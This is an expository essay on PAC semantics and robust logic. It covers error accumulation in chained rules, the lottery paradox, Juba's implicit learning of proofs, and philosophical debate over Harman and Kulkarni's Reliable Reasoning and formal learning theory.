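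Valiant proved a result of this kind for chaining. Juba points out that it holds for every classically valid argument. If a conclusion follows from k premises with error rates ε₁, …, ε_k, its own error rate is at most ε₁ + … + ε_k. The premises may come from experience, a textbook or both. Juba imagines a visitor to an aviary who knows that the birds there fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time most of the birds don't seem to eat fish, so the visitor concludes that most of them can fly. The visitor needed both sources, because the observation didn't cover flying and the two general facts didn't cover how many birds eat fish. If 90% of the birds eat no fish, at least 90% can fly. If "they fly unless they are penguins" is wrong about 2% of the birds, the guarantee drops to 88%.

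In this sense deduction and induction fit together. The learner first uses induction to infer from a sample that a rule holds in most scenes. Reasoning within a scene is then ordinary, exact deduction. The error rate of the conclusion reflects the error that the inductive step may have introduced.

If two rules are each true in 90% of scenes, both are true in exactly 80% when they fail in entirely different scenes, and in 90% when they fail in the same ones. Their conclusion would be true in 81% of scenes (0.9 × 0.9) if the failures were independent and the conclusion were always false when a rule failed. Juba proves that, in general, nobody can improve on simply adding the failure rates without knowing more about D. The Bayesian's extra work helps here, because a model of the whole distribution includes how the failures overlap.

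### What long chains cost

As a conclusion relies on more rules, their errors add up and soon leave no guarantee that it is accurate. The table gives the lowest accuracy a conclusion can have for a given number of rules.

| Accuracy of each rule | 2 rules | 10 rules | 100 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

For a conclusion reached in a hundred steps to be 90% accurate, each rule must be 99.9% accurate. In the heap argument, an average error of 1 in 9,999 per step adds up to 1 over the 9,999 steps, so the accuracy of the conclusion is not guaranteed.

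Greater accuracy requires more examples, in proportion to 1/ε. For a conjunction over 20 features and δ = 0.01, the bound for finite classes gives 266 examples for 90% accuracy. Suppose instead that the system needs a hundred such rules, each 99.9% accurate, with a 99% chance that all of them are learned successfully. The risks of failed learning add up just as the errors do, so each rule can have a δ of only 0.0001. The bound then gives 31,183 examples, about 117 times as many.

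Almost all of that increase comes from the accuracy rather than the number of rules. In an earlier paper also called *Knowledge Infusion*, Valiant (2006) observed that a system can learn many concepts from the same data. Learning a thousand rules instead of a hundred to the same standard would require 33,486 examples, or 7% more. However, someone would have to supply labels for all thousand concepts, and Valiant acknowledged that preparing suitable teaching materials is itself a challenge.

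The bound on the number of examples is higher if the system applies its rules to every pair of objects in a scene. A statement that is true throughout a scene can be applied there any number of times without adding to the risk of error. But a learner usually measures a rule's accuracy over single pairs of objects. A scene with ten objects has 100 ordered pairs, counting an object paired with itself, so applying 100 rules to every pair takes 10,000 applications. Cheng's version of the soundness proof divides the permitted error among all of them. For every conclusion to be correct in 90% of scenes, each application may be wrong only once in 100,000 times, and the bound rises to about 3.1 million examples. The bound still grows polynomially, as Valiant promised.

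Accuracy can also be misleading for rare events. If a rule predicts revenge for 1% of pairs and has an error rate of 0.1%, at most a tenth of those predictions are wrong. If it predicts revenge for only 0.1% of pairs, all of those predictions could be wrong at the same error rate.

### The lottery paradox

Philosophers knew a version of this difficulty long before PAC learning. Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961, and *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) retells it with 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each one that it will lose. But these hundred beliefs together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

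*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* argues that concluding your lottery ticket will lose is an entirely reasonable use of default reasoning, and that someone who buys a ticket should go on living on that assumption. It rejects the weaker position that you should believe only that the ticket will probably lose, because this gives up too much.

PAC semantics allows the belief about each ticket but blocks the absurd conclusion. "Ticket 1 will lose" is 0.99-valid, "tickets 1 to 10 will all lose" is 0.9-valid, and "all 100 tickets will lose" is 0-valid, so it carries no guarantee. Adding the error probabilities gives the exact answer here because no two tickets can both win. *Some Properties of Plausible Reasoning* (2013) makes the same calculation for a million tickets and finds that the error bound on "no one will win" is 1. It also describes a logic of defaults that drops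 the numbers, keeps only "likely" and "by default", and leads to the paradox.

The drawback of this solution is that a conclusion in PAC semantics can be less reliable than any of its premises, so the reasoner has to keep track of the errors behind it. This is unnecessary in mathematics, where a theorem is as good a premise as an axiom, however long its proof. A person who believes everything that is at least 99% likely, and also everything that follows from those beliefs, is not keeping track of these errors.

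Valiant met the same problem in his 1998 design, though he did not mention lotteries. His system contains perhaps hundreds of thousands of units, each of which recognises one concept. If there are 200,000 units and each is correct on 99% of inputs, then on average 2,000 are wrong on any given input. Some will signal "horse" while others signal "dog". He proposed a second set of units that learn from past cases which signals should override which. The "horse" signal might count only if three particular other units are inactive. This does not make every unit correct at once, but the system only needs the few that affect its next action to be correct.

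### When reasoning changes the scene

The 80% figure comes from measuring both rules on the same distribution of complete scenes. A working system sees incomplete scenes, and each step of reasoning fills something in. Valiant's 2026 paper therefore gives the guarantee only if the rules continue to hold for the distribution of scenes while the system is updating those scenes.

Valiant's treatment of missing information addresses a standard puzzle in artificial intelligence. Told only that Tweety is a bird, most people conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary deduction doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add another. In Valiant's system, a unit for "penguin" can have the value 0 both when the bird is not a penguin and when nobody has said whether it is. The system learns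 from experience that a bird with penguin = 0 usually flies. This rule is reliable because people usually mention it when a bird is a penguin.

Reasoning can take the system outside the experience it learned from. For example, a text might describe an animal that laid its egg on the Antarctic ice. The system uses one rule to infer from the egg that the animal is a bird. Because the text never uses the word "penguin", the flying rule then applies, and the system concludes that the animal flies. Both rules may be highly accurate on the scenes from which the system learned them. But it learned the flying rule from texts that called something a bird, and here it applies the rule to a different sort of scene, where it has only inferred that the animal is a bird.

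One remedy, which Valiant describes in the 1998 paper, is to train the units in sequence, so that each learns from the outputs of earlier units, including their mistakes. An error then need not spread to later units, because they have learned to account for it. If the egg rule regularly identifies penguins only as birds, a flying rule trained on such scenes can learn to treat ice as a sign that the bird can't fly.

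### An experiment with missing words

Loizos Michael and Valiant tested chaining on about half a million news sentences in their 2008 paper *A First Experimental Demonstration of Massive Knowledge Infusion*. For each of 268 target words, the system had to decide whether that word was the one missing from a sentence, given the rest of the sentence.

Cheng's review describes how they turned each sentence into a scene. The words became objects, verbs became relations between them, and further relations recorded which words stood close together. The system first learned a set of rules and applied them to all the scenes, adding whatever conclusions they gave. It then learned a rule for the target word from these enriched scenes and took its test on enriched scenes too. The baseline used only the nearby words and their parts of speech, without chaining, which had already worked well for other language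 tasks. These are the average accuracies over the 268 words:

| Information in the scenes | Without chaining | With chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Words and verb relations | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| Words and nearby words (the baseline) | 78.0% | no result |
| All of these | 78.7% | 80.2% |

The precision and recall that Cheng reproduces imply that about half the test cases were positive, so guessing would score roughly 50%.

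With all the information available, chaining added 1.6 percentage points and improved the accuracy for 195 of the 268 words. The gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.0 points. When the system had no information about nearby words, chaining added 8.3 points, but accuracy stayed below the baseline. Some of this larger gain may come from information that nearby words provide more directly.

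Michael and Valiant also tried enriching only the training scenes or only the test scenes. Neither gave notable results, because the training scenes no longer matched the test scenes, and PAC learning requires both to come from the same distribution.

The experiment does not test the error arithmetic. If the enriching rules were about 80% accurate, like the rules for the target words, adding the error rates would guarantee only 60% accuracy for a chain of two. The system did better because the final rule was learned from scenes that already contained the earlier rules' mistakes, as in the 1998 design. Michael and Valiant found that rules learned from ordinary text can be reliable enough for other rules to build on, at least for one round of enrichment. Longer chains are a harder test, and Valiant now calls the experiment small-scale.

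### Knowledge without a theory

In his 2013 book, *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant divides knowledge into the theoryful and the theoryless. Knowledge is theoryful if a good explanatory theory supports it, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse. It is theoryless if people act on it successfully without such a theory, as when they judge whether a stranger is annoyed. The boundary can move, since people once predicted eclipses from observed patterns. Robust logic is meant for reasoning with theoryless knowledge, where nobody can write down accurate axioms but examples are plentiful.

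Errors accumulate with each step of reasoning, which suggests why some subjects allow much longer arguments than others. An astronomer can calculate through thousands of steps because the laws used at each step are almost exact. An argument about why Bob is avoiding Sue should be short because it relies on less accurate rules about how people behave.

Even a short chain of rules can answer a question unlike any the reasoner has been trained on. Valiant's example is "Did Aristotle own a coffee making machine?" People answer at once, though nobody has taught them which appliances Greek philosophers owned. Presumably they combine what they know about when Aristotle lived with what they know about when such machines appeared. Cheng reports that Valiant insists on explicit rules partly because chaining them can handle situations too rare for a learner to have enough data about.

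The PAC guarantee gives this attractive account of how people manage such questions less support than one might think. An 80% guarantee applies to the average over all the scenes in D. If questions about ancient philosophers and modern appliances make up one scene in a million, the reasoner could get every one of them wrong and hardly affect the average. To trust the answer about Aristotle, we also have to assume that the two rules are as reliable in this odd combination as they are elsewhere. That is plausible here, because the dates of Aristotle's life have nothing to do with coffee. The same assumption was false for the egg on the ice, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the PAC guarantee alone.

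Chaining has become more prominent in Valiant's later work. In his 2024 book *The Importance of Being Educable*, Valiant argues that humans are set apart by educability, a capacity to acquire and apply knowledge. *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024) briefly defines an educable system as one with three abilities. It can learn from experience in the PAC sense, take instruction by absorbing and following an explicit rule or recipe, and chain what it has acquired in both ways, perhaps at widely different times, using robust logic and the Mind's Eye. Valiant's theory is that all three abilities together describe something uniquely human, and that no two of them would.

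The error arithmetic is harder to apply to rules learned through instruction. When a learner gets a rule from examples, the number of examples limits its probable error. A rule from a teacher comes with no such limit, and Valiant stresses that nothing in the definition of educability enables the system to check whether what it has been taught is true. He regards this as a fundamental vulnerability for both people and machines. A student in a lecture course on quantum mechanics, for example, can't repeat all the experiments that support the theory.

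In 1998 Valiant had suggested treating such rules as working hypotheses, which the system discards or refines when they conflict with what it observes. If it has been told that P implies R and that Q implies not-R, it can observe cases where both P and Q hold and learn which rule should override the other. This works for rules about things the system encounters often enough, but it is little help with a claim about something that happened centuries ago.

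## Learning and reasoning in a single procedure

In Valiant's designs, a system first turns its examples into rules and then reasons with the rules. Some researchers accept PAC semantics, on which a statement need only be true in most scenes, but object to separating these two steps. Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, call the tension between deduction and induction "perhaps the most fundamental issue" in areas such as philosophy, cognition and artificial intelligence. They credit Valiant with recognising that learning should be integrated with deduction. Their approach integrates the two more tightly by leaving out the explicit rules.

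One motive for combining learning and reasoning is the number of rules that common sense requires. In the university course notes *Lecture 18*, Juba and Li (2015) give an estimate of 10 to 100 million pieces of knowledge. Cyc, a project that has been recording such knowledge since 1983, had 7 million assertions and was still far from complete. A system that learns its rules avoids this labour, but finding the rules may be infeasible, and most will be irrelevant to the question at hand.

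### Learning to Reason

In *Learning to Reason* (1994, expanded 1997), Khardon and Roth judge a learner by how well it answers questions about the world it has learned from, not by the rule it produces. Their main results include efficient methods for learning to reason with two kinds of knowledge. The first kind allows no efficient reasoning when written as formulas, and the second is a kind that nobody knew how to learn in the usual sense.

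Adding a learning problem can make a reasoning problem easier. To show that a conclusion follows from a formula, a reasoner must rule out every case in which the formula is true and the conclusion false. With 100 features there are about 10^30 possible cases, and every known method needs an enormous search for some formulas. But a reasoner with a random sample of complete cases can check the conclusion in each of them. With 1,060 examples, the proportion in which the conclusion is true has at least a 99% chance of being within five percentage points of the proportion in the whole distribution, however many features there are. The formula that describes this world may be hard to learn and hard to reason with, but the reasoner doesn't need it, because the examples already conform to it.

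The general problem remains as hard as before. A reasoner that works from a sample can draw conclusions only about the world its examples came from, and it can determine only whether those conclusions are true in nearly all cases.

This simple check also requires complete examples. If nobody saw whether a bird can fly, that example can't be used to check "it flies". In *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View* (1999), Khardon and Roth found methods for partly hidden examples, with a trade-off between what the system can learn, how much help it gets and which questions it can answer. They wanted to avoid theorem-proving, but Juba brought it back in 2012, which let him handle hidden information more generally.

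### A proof for each example

Juba's method, known as implicit learning, takes a query, some stated knowledge and a sample of partly hidden examples. For each example, the algorithm fills in the visible facts and searches for a short proof of the query from those facts and the stated knowledge. It accepts the query if the search fails on at most a fraction ε of the examples.

For instance, the visitor to the aviary knows that the birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. Suppose the visitor also knows that birds that eat seed don't eat fish. The query is "it flies", ε is 0.1, and the visitor watches 922 randomly chosen birds at feeding time, none of which flies while being watched.

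| What the visitor sees | Birds | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| It takes seed | 500 | It eats no fish, so it is no penguin, so it flies |
| It refuses fish | 372 | It is no penguin, so it flies |
| It eats fish | 30 | No proof |
| It is asleep | 20 | No proof |

The search fails on 50 birds. Up to 92 failures are allowed, so the algorithm accepts.

This result relies on an unstated rule that every bird takes seed or refuses fish. Together with the stated knowledge, the rule implies that every bird flies. It can be seen to hold for 872 of the 922 birds, but the algorithm never formulates it. Instead, the algorithm finds one proof for the birds that take seed and another for those that refuse fish.

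### The guarantee

The number of examples depends on the permitted risk of a wrong answer, δ, and on a margin γ on either side of ε:

m = (1 / 2γ²) · ln(1/δ).

With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives the 922 birds. A counterexample is a bird that can't fly even though all the stated knowledge is true of it. If more than 15% of birds (ε + γ) are counterexamples, the algorithm rejects the query with probability at least 99%. It accepts with at least that probability if there are unstated premises that complete a short proof of the query, and a random example has at least a 95% chance (1 − ε + γ) of showing all of them to be true. Otherwise, it may do either.

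The guarantee against wrongly accepting a query depends on the soundness of deduction. A valid proof can't lead from truths to a falsehood, so the search must fail on every counterexample, whatever is hidden. If 15% of birds are counterexamples, we would expect at least 138 failures among 922 birds, and the chance of 92 or fewer is below 1%. Hiding facts can only add failures, as with the twenty sleeping birds, which count against the query even though they may all be able to fly. This guarantee therefore holds however the facts are hidden, as long as the visible ones are true.

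The guarantee of acceptance depends on a property of many proof systems. Filling in some of the facts in a valid proof leaves a valid proof that is no longer than the original. In an example where the unstated premises are visibly true, the proof no longer needs to assume them, so the algorithm can find a proof from the stated knowledge alone.

A penguin that refuses fish contradicts the visitor's stated knowledge. Because anything follows from a contradiction, the algorithm counts that bird as a success. The visitor therefore still has to add the error rate of the stated knowledge to that of the conclusion.

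Juba's algorithm reverses Valiant's order by making deductions about each example first and then generalising once, from the proportion of successes. Since it estimates only that one proportion, the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of features or possible rules. Even for 1,000 queries chosen in advance, 2,303 examples are enough to give a 99% chance of meeting the guarantee for all of them.

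The change of order also affects how errors add up. Suppose a proof needs ten unstated premises, each visibly true in 99% of scenes. Adding the error rates guarantees only 90% accuracy for the conclusion. But if the premises all fail in the same scenes, the proof succeeds in 99% of them, and Juba's algorithm will detect this because it counts how often the whole proof succeeds.

### What the method avoids and what it gives up

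Juba's algorithm can benefit from an imperfect rule without solving the intractable problem of finding the best-fitting one, because the theorem requires only that suitable premises exist. Programs that plan actions, for example, usually rely on the imperfect rule that nothing changes unless an action changes it. This rule is useful even though it sometimes fails, as when the wind blows a door shut.

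The algorithm partly avoids the difficulty by limiting itself to premises that the examples show to be true. For instance, the premise that no bird in the aviary is a penguin may be true, but it doesn't help a visitor who can't tell. Juba argues that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because checking whether a partly hidden example makes a formula true can itself be infeasible.

The search for proofs also has to be limited, since finding proofs is intractable in general. One of Juba's limits caps the number of statements, s, that someone checking the proof must keep in memory at once. With n features, the time for each example then grows as n^(2(s−1)). The proof about the birds needs room for two statements, so the time grows as n², which is 400 for 20 features. With room for three, it grows as n⁴, which is 160,000. Learning multiplies the search time by the number of examples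 but doesn't otherwise make the search harder. If a query is true but has only complicated proofs, the algorithm may reject it.

Examples can even make proofs easier to find. Juba (2013), in *PAC Quasi-automatizability of Resolution over Restricted Distributions*, considers examples in which each fact is hidden at random, independently of the others. Suppose half the facts are visible and each is equally likely to be true or false. A statement that joins 30 independent conditions with "or" then has about a 1 in 5,600 chance of not being visibly true. Because long statements are almost always visibly true, the algorithm can set them aside and search only short ones. For certain distributions, this finds proofs in only slightly more than polynomial time, far faster than the best general method then known. The result depends on facts being hidden at random, though, and people rarely leave facts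 out of a text at random.

The biggest drawback is that the algorithm returns only "accept", so the visitor gets no theory to read, criticise or teach to someone else. The algorithm also has to keep its examples and search them again for each new query. Valiant's rules take more work to obtain, but a system can apply them to any number of new scenes. Learning first therefore makes sense if the rules are feasible to learn and the system will use them often. Juba's approach suits occasional questions that depend on rules nobody can find.

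### Infinite domains, noisy measurements and several agents

Juba's 2012 paper deals with a fixed, finite list of features. Belle and Juba extended the method to general statements about infinitely many objects. In one of their examples, the reasoner knows that everyone is a graduate student or a professor and that everyone except Charles is a graduate student. To decide whether Logan is a graduate student, the reasoner needs to consider only Charles, Logan and one arbitrary other person, say Jean. The knowledge and the query name only Charles and Logan, so everybody else is interchangeable with Jean. In general, the reasoner needs as many extra names as the largest number of variables in any single statement.

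This works only for queries about named individuals. If the domain is infinite, no finite observation can show that a statement about everything in it is true. To make the reasoning tractable, Belle and Juba also limit how many times it can split into cases, so it misses some valid conclusions.

*Learning Implicitly with Noisy Data in Linear Arithmetic* (Rader, Mocanu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to imprecise measurements. Its example is a fitness watch that calculates stress as the heart rate minus five times the number of percentage points by which blood oxygen exceeds 90%, and raises an alarm when stress is above 50. A heart rate of 92 with 99% oxygen gives 47, so there is no alarm. If the oxygen reading is missing, blood oxygen is still known to lie between 90% and 100%, so any heart rate above 100 proves that stress is above 50. The same reasoning works for a range of possible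 heart rates, provided that the true value lies within it.

Rader and colleagues also produced the first implementation and tested it on problems of finding the best value obtainable under a set of constraints. They compared it with IncaLP, a program that learns the constraints explicitly and then solves the problem. The implicit method was significantly faster, and its advantage grew with the size of the problem. With noisy data it still found approximate solutions, whereas IncaLP often found no model. The comparison favours the implicit method because it only has to produce an answer, while IncaLP, when it succeeds, also produces constraints that people can inspect and reuse.

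*Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (2023) extends implicit learning to reasoning about what several agents believe. It does not guarantee that such reasoning stays tractable, and leaves that for future work.

### Recovering the rules

Juba (2019) later looked for a way to get readable rules back without learning everything first. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* modifies algorithms that search backwards from a query so that they learn the rules they need during the search. These rules can also be used beyond the original query. For instance, an analyst could check whether they hold for future transactions and inspect the exceptions.

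In *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, published in October 2026, Luise Ge and Juba do the same for general statements such as "all squirrels are grey". Implicit learning relies only on premises that can be observed to be true. Nobody can observe that a statement about infinitely many things is true, so Ge and Juba's algorithm instead accepts a rule if no example shows it to be false.

This is reasonable only if false rules tend to have visible counterexamples. If squirrels of other colours always hide from observers, a forest with only grey squirrels produces the same data as a forest with many squirrels of other colours. Ge and Juba therefore assume that whenever a rule is false in a scene, the visible facts include a counterexample with probability at least η. They prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. For a single rule fixed in advance, ln(1/δ)/(ηε) examples without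 a counterexample are enough. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 93 examples if every violation is visible and 461 if only a fifth are. As η approaches zero, the number grows without limit.

Suppose the stated knowledge is that squirrels live in trees and eat nuts. If the data contain no squirrel that is visibly another colour, the algorithm accepts "all squirrels are grey" at once as a learned rule. If the data contain a brown squirrel, it looks for a proof that uses the stated knowledge. It can't prove the rule from nut-eating, because some nut-eaters in the data aren't grey. But every animal seen living in a tree is grey, so the algorithm returns a proof from the premises that squirrels live in trees and that tree-dwellers are grey. At least one of these premises must be wrong about the brown squirrel, and because the proof is explicit, a reader knows which premises to check.

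Explicit rules make the method more demanding. The algorithm chooses among many candidate rules, and a false one might fit the examples by chance, so the number of examples needed grows with the size of the vocabulary. For proofs that need room for three statements, it grows slightly faster than the square of the number of basic statements. Ge and Juba's guarantee that the algorithm will find a proof also holds only if the rules it has to learn are true without exception. If the algorithm tolerated a few exceptions to each rule, the total error would generally grow with the number of learned rules, as in Valiant's logic. Ge and Juba leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

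## Philosophers who judge induction by its reliability

Valiant and Juba each try to bring deduction and induction together, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the electrical engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni doubt that the two were ever in competition. In their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), they treat deductive logic as a theory of what follows from what, and induction as a way of changing one's beliefs. On this view, it is a mistake to fault induction for lacking the certainty of deduction. They ask instead how reliable a method of forming beliefs is, and they use statistical learning theory, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis founded, to study this.

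### Logic is not a theory of inference

Suppose you believe that all ravens are black and that the bird on your lawn is a raven. It follows that the bird is black. Then you look again and judge that it is white. Your beliefs now contradict one another, but logic doesn't determine which to give up. Perhaps the bird is a gull, perhaps some ravens are white, or perhaps the light made a black bird look white.

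Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of “Reliable Reasoning”*, rely on cases in which a conclusion follows from what someone believes, but that person shouldn't infer it. Good reasoning sometimes leads people to abandon a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. In the lottery paradox, for instance, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose shouldn't infer that no ticket will win. Likewise, a mathematician who validly derives an absurd result from a plausible lemma will reject the lemma.

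If this is right, the familiar contrast between reliable deduction and unreliable induction compares different kinds of thing, because validity is a relation between statements and induction is something people do. Even someone who reasons only about mathematics needs a policy for changing beliefs, and logic doesn't supply one.

Deduction and induction still differ, however. A person who adds to a stock of true beliefs only what follows from them will never add a false one, but a person who generalises from ravens has no such guarantee. Hume's question about what supports the generalisation doesn't depend on mistaking logic for a theory of inference. Harman and Kulkarni's argument is more convincing as advice that, if no method of generalising is infallible, we should find out how often each one goes wrong.

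### Reliability as the aim

Many philosophers use a different test for methods of inference, called reflective equilibrium, in which you adjust your methods and beliefs until they fit together. Harman and Kulkarni accept that people do this, and they think jurors typically reach verdicts similarly. But they cite evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable. They add that it is hard to stay in equilibrium if you can't believe your own methods are reliable.

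*Reliable Reasoning* judges a method by the statistical likelihood that it leads to correct conclusions. As in PAC learning, the examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Unlike Valiant's basic model, the book's model allows cases with the same features to have different labels. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in a review of the book, use the example of a post office machine that has to decide whether a scrawl is meant as a Q. If one in ten people who produce a certain scrawl mean an O, the best policy is to answer Q every time and be wrong about a tenth of those scrawls. The rule with the lowest achievable error is called the Bayes rule.

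Harman and Kulkarni use the term "enumerative induction" for the method of choosing, from a class of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. The condition for success is again that the class has a finite VC dimension. You can then calculate in advance how many examples will make the chosen rule very probably almost as good as the best one in the class. Harman and Kulkarni present this result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis as one kind of response to the problem of induction, because it is an a priori mathematical result about induction.

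The guarantee is limited because even the best rule in the class may be a bad one. If the best conjunction for recognising lions is wrong 30% of the time, a learner restricted to conjunctions will be wrong at least that often. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) therefore describes the justification for the method as relative to the chosen class. A learner also needs more data to do nearly as well as the best rule when that rule is imperfect. For conjunctions over 20 features, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the standard bound rises from 532 examples to 21,817.

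A learner can avoid committing to one limited class by using Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, which arranges the rules in a sequence of ever larger classes, for example with straight boundaries, then quadratic, then cubic. The method chooses a rule by balancing how many mistakes the rule makes on the data against how far along the sequence the rule first appears. With suitable classes, the expected error approaches that of the Bayes rule as the data accumulate, whatever the distribution. But the learner can no longer fix in advance a number of examples that is sure to be enough.

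Kelly and Mayo-Wilson object that this understates the method's merits. Vapnik valued it mainly for small samples, where it gives an upper limit on a rule's true error. The limit is the rule's error on the sample plus a penalty that depends on the VC dimension and the sample size. Vapnik's version picks the class of rules with the lowest limit.

### What they leave out of Valiant's theory

Harman and Kulkarni's standard leaves out how long it takes to find the rule with the fewest mistakes. Conjunctions easily meet this standard, even though finding the best conjunction is NP-hard in the agnostic setting.

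By contrast, Servedio describes the field that grew out of Valiant's paper as the study of learning from the perspective of efficient algorithms and computational complexity. The two traditions overlap. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford call the distinction between statistical and computational learning theory "rather artificial" to some extent, and they use the VC dimension, which comes from the statistical side. Harman and Kulkarni's omission suits their question, because they ask what conclusions the data can support, not whether anyone could find those conclusions in a reasonable time.

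### Changing conditions and enormous samples

Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009) contains four commentaries on the book and a reply from Harman and Kulkarni. The statistician Glenn Shafer doubts that many real applications satisfy the i.i.d. assumption. He recalls that Jacob Bernoulli wrote to Leibniz in 1703 about using past deaths to estimate how likely a young person is to outlive an old one. Leibniz answered that new diseases appear, so past deaths, however many are observed, don't limit what may happen later. Shafer adds that the data sets used to compare learning methods generally fail statistical tests of the assumption, and that researchers routinely shuffle them before applying methods that depend on it.

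Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption holds well enough in some useful applications, such as reading handwritten zip codes, and that the basic theory still works if conditions change slowly. They also point to extensions for some processes that change over time. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a learner who relies on it needs some reason to think conditions are changing slowly.

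Shafer suggests that some methods succeed for a different reason. They may need only the relation between features and labels to stay the same, even if the mix of cases changes. For instance, a post office may receive mail from different towns at Christmas without any change in what a given scrawl is likely to mean.

He also objects that the theory's bounds need "cosmic" sample sizes before they guarantee anything interesting. His target is the support vector machine, then a leading classification method. It in effect maps each case into a space with many more dimensions and separates the positive cases from the negative ones there. Suppose each scrawl is a grid of 16 × 16 grey pixels. Linear rules over these 256 numbers have a VC dimension of 257, and the general formula that gave 5,135 examples for "medium build" gives about 330,000. If the mapping adds every product of two pixels, the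 VC dimension rises to 33,153 and the number of examples to about 43 million.

Shafer attributes the success of support vector machines to a good choice of mapping, and wonders whether that choice is itself a kind of induction. Harman and Kulkarni agree that the choice is crucial and call it more an art than a science, but they don't discuss the sample sizes. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson partly address these in their review, where they explain that the machines separate the cases with a thick slab instead of a thin boundary, which can lower the VC dimension again.

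### Prediction without understanding

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks reliability is only one of the aims of induction. He could reliably conclude that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, but doing so would be pointless. People also want to understand why things happen, so they infer the existence of things they can't observe. Such inferences often fail, as they did for phlogiston, but they also led to the discovery of electrons, genes and viruses. Thagard worries that a psychologist who cared only about reliability would record regularities in behaviour and never mention beliefs or desires.

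Harman and Kulkarni answer that the labels in the data may stand for unobservable things. Experts could label examples with people's mental states, and a learner could predict those states from behaviour. Harman and Kulkarni also suggest that the choice of hypothesis class may favour rules that provide understanding. But the first reply works only if somebody already has the concept of a mental state and can recognise one. It doesn't explain how anyone came to believe in viruses before there were experts to label them.

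The psychologist Stephen José Hanson raises a similar problem from his own work. He and a colleague trained a support vector machine to tell from brain scans whether people were looking at faces or houses, and it was right 92% of the time. To learn which parts of the brain mattered, they needed a further procedure and strong assumptions that were probably false. Hanson accuses the book of romanticising support vector machines and doubts that they have anything to do with human thought. Harman and Kulkarni reply that the book discusses them as one approach among many, and that it is too early to rule out a connection with human thought. They leave open when it is worth looking for underlying principles instead of settling for good predictions.

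They also concede more broadly that the commentaries reveal "a serious error in our exposition", because they never meant statistical learning theory to be a complete theory of inductive reasoning. This makes the book easier to defend but limits what it achieves. Their argument about logic applies to every change of belief, but their mathematics mainly covers classifying new cases that resemble old ones.

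### Justified methods and justified beliefs

Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni’s “Reliable Reasoning”*, asks what the theory offers a traveller who is about to board an aeroplane and wants to hear that there is good reason to believe the aerodynamic theory behind its design. According to Strevens, a theorist who justifies methods by where they lead in the long run can't give the traveller that assurance, and can only say that scientists reached the aerodynamic theory by a method that will eventually arrive at the truth.

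Harman and Kulkarni reply that a learning method does provide one kind of evidential support. The method uses the data to select a rule, and the rule assigns a label to a new case, so the data and the features of the case together support that label. The reply is strongest when the VC dimension is finite, because we can then also tell the traveller how unlikely the method was to produce a bad rule from that much data. Structural risk minimisation, as Harman and Kulkarni present it, provides no such figure, so the complaint has more force there.

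Strevens also points out that the rule with the lowest error need not be true. A rule that always reads a certain scrawl as a Q is useful, but if you know that a tenth of the writers mean an O, you know that the rule is sometimes wrong. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson cite a more surprising case from Vapnik. Even if you know the degree of the polynomial that generated your data, a polynomial of lower degree often predicts better when the sample is small, and the method then selects a hypothesis that you know to be false.

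Accurate prediction can also be a poor guide to action. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson observe that nicotine stains on clothes predict lung cancer, but a government laundry programme wouldn't prevent the cancer. The programme would change the distribution of the data, so the PAC guarantee would no longer apply. They recommend inferring causes from the data instead, and think a theory of inquiry that aims at truth could explain how to do this.

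### Whether all ravens are black

The aim of formal learning theory is truth in this sense. The theory grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly, Clark Glymour and Oliver Schulte developed it as a theory of scientific method. A method succeeds "in the limit" if it eventually reaches the correct answer and keeps it, whichever of the possibilities under consideration is true. The original theory makes no assumptions about probabilities.

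The claim "all ravens are black" shows how this differs from the statistical standard. Suppose an ornithologist plans to accept the claim if 90 ravens drawn at random are all black. If more than 5% of ravens were some other colour, the chance of this result would be below 1%, so the ornithologist has less than a 1% chance of adopting a rule that is wrong about more than 5% of ravens. But if one raven in 10,000 is white, a sample of 90 will contain no white ones about 99% of the time. It would take 46,050 ravens to have a 99% chance of finding one, and no finite number of random draws makes it certain.

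In formal learning theory, the ravens may arrive in any order, even one that an enemy has chosen. Schulte's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares several methods. A bold method answers that all ravens are black once the first one is, and changes its answer only if a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical method gives no answer until such a raven appears. A contrary method first answers that some raven is not black, and in the version below it drops that answer after 50 black ravens.

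| Method | All ravens are black | The 91st raven is the first white one |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | Right from the first raven | Wrong until the 91st, then right |
| Sceptical | Never answers | Right from the 91st |
| Contrary | Wrong until the 50th, then right | Right, then wrong from the 50th to the 90th, then right |

The bold method ends up right in both worlds, and would do so no matter when the first white raven appeared. The sceptic fails if all ravens are black, because the sceptic never says so. This argument grants that the next raven could always be white, so it doesn't assume that nature is uniform. It shows only that anyone who wants the right answer in every case has to risk a generalisation at some point.

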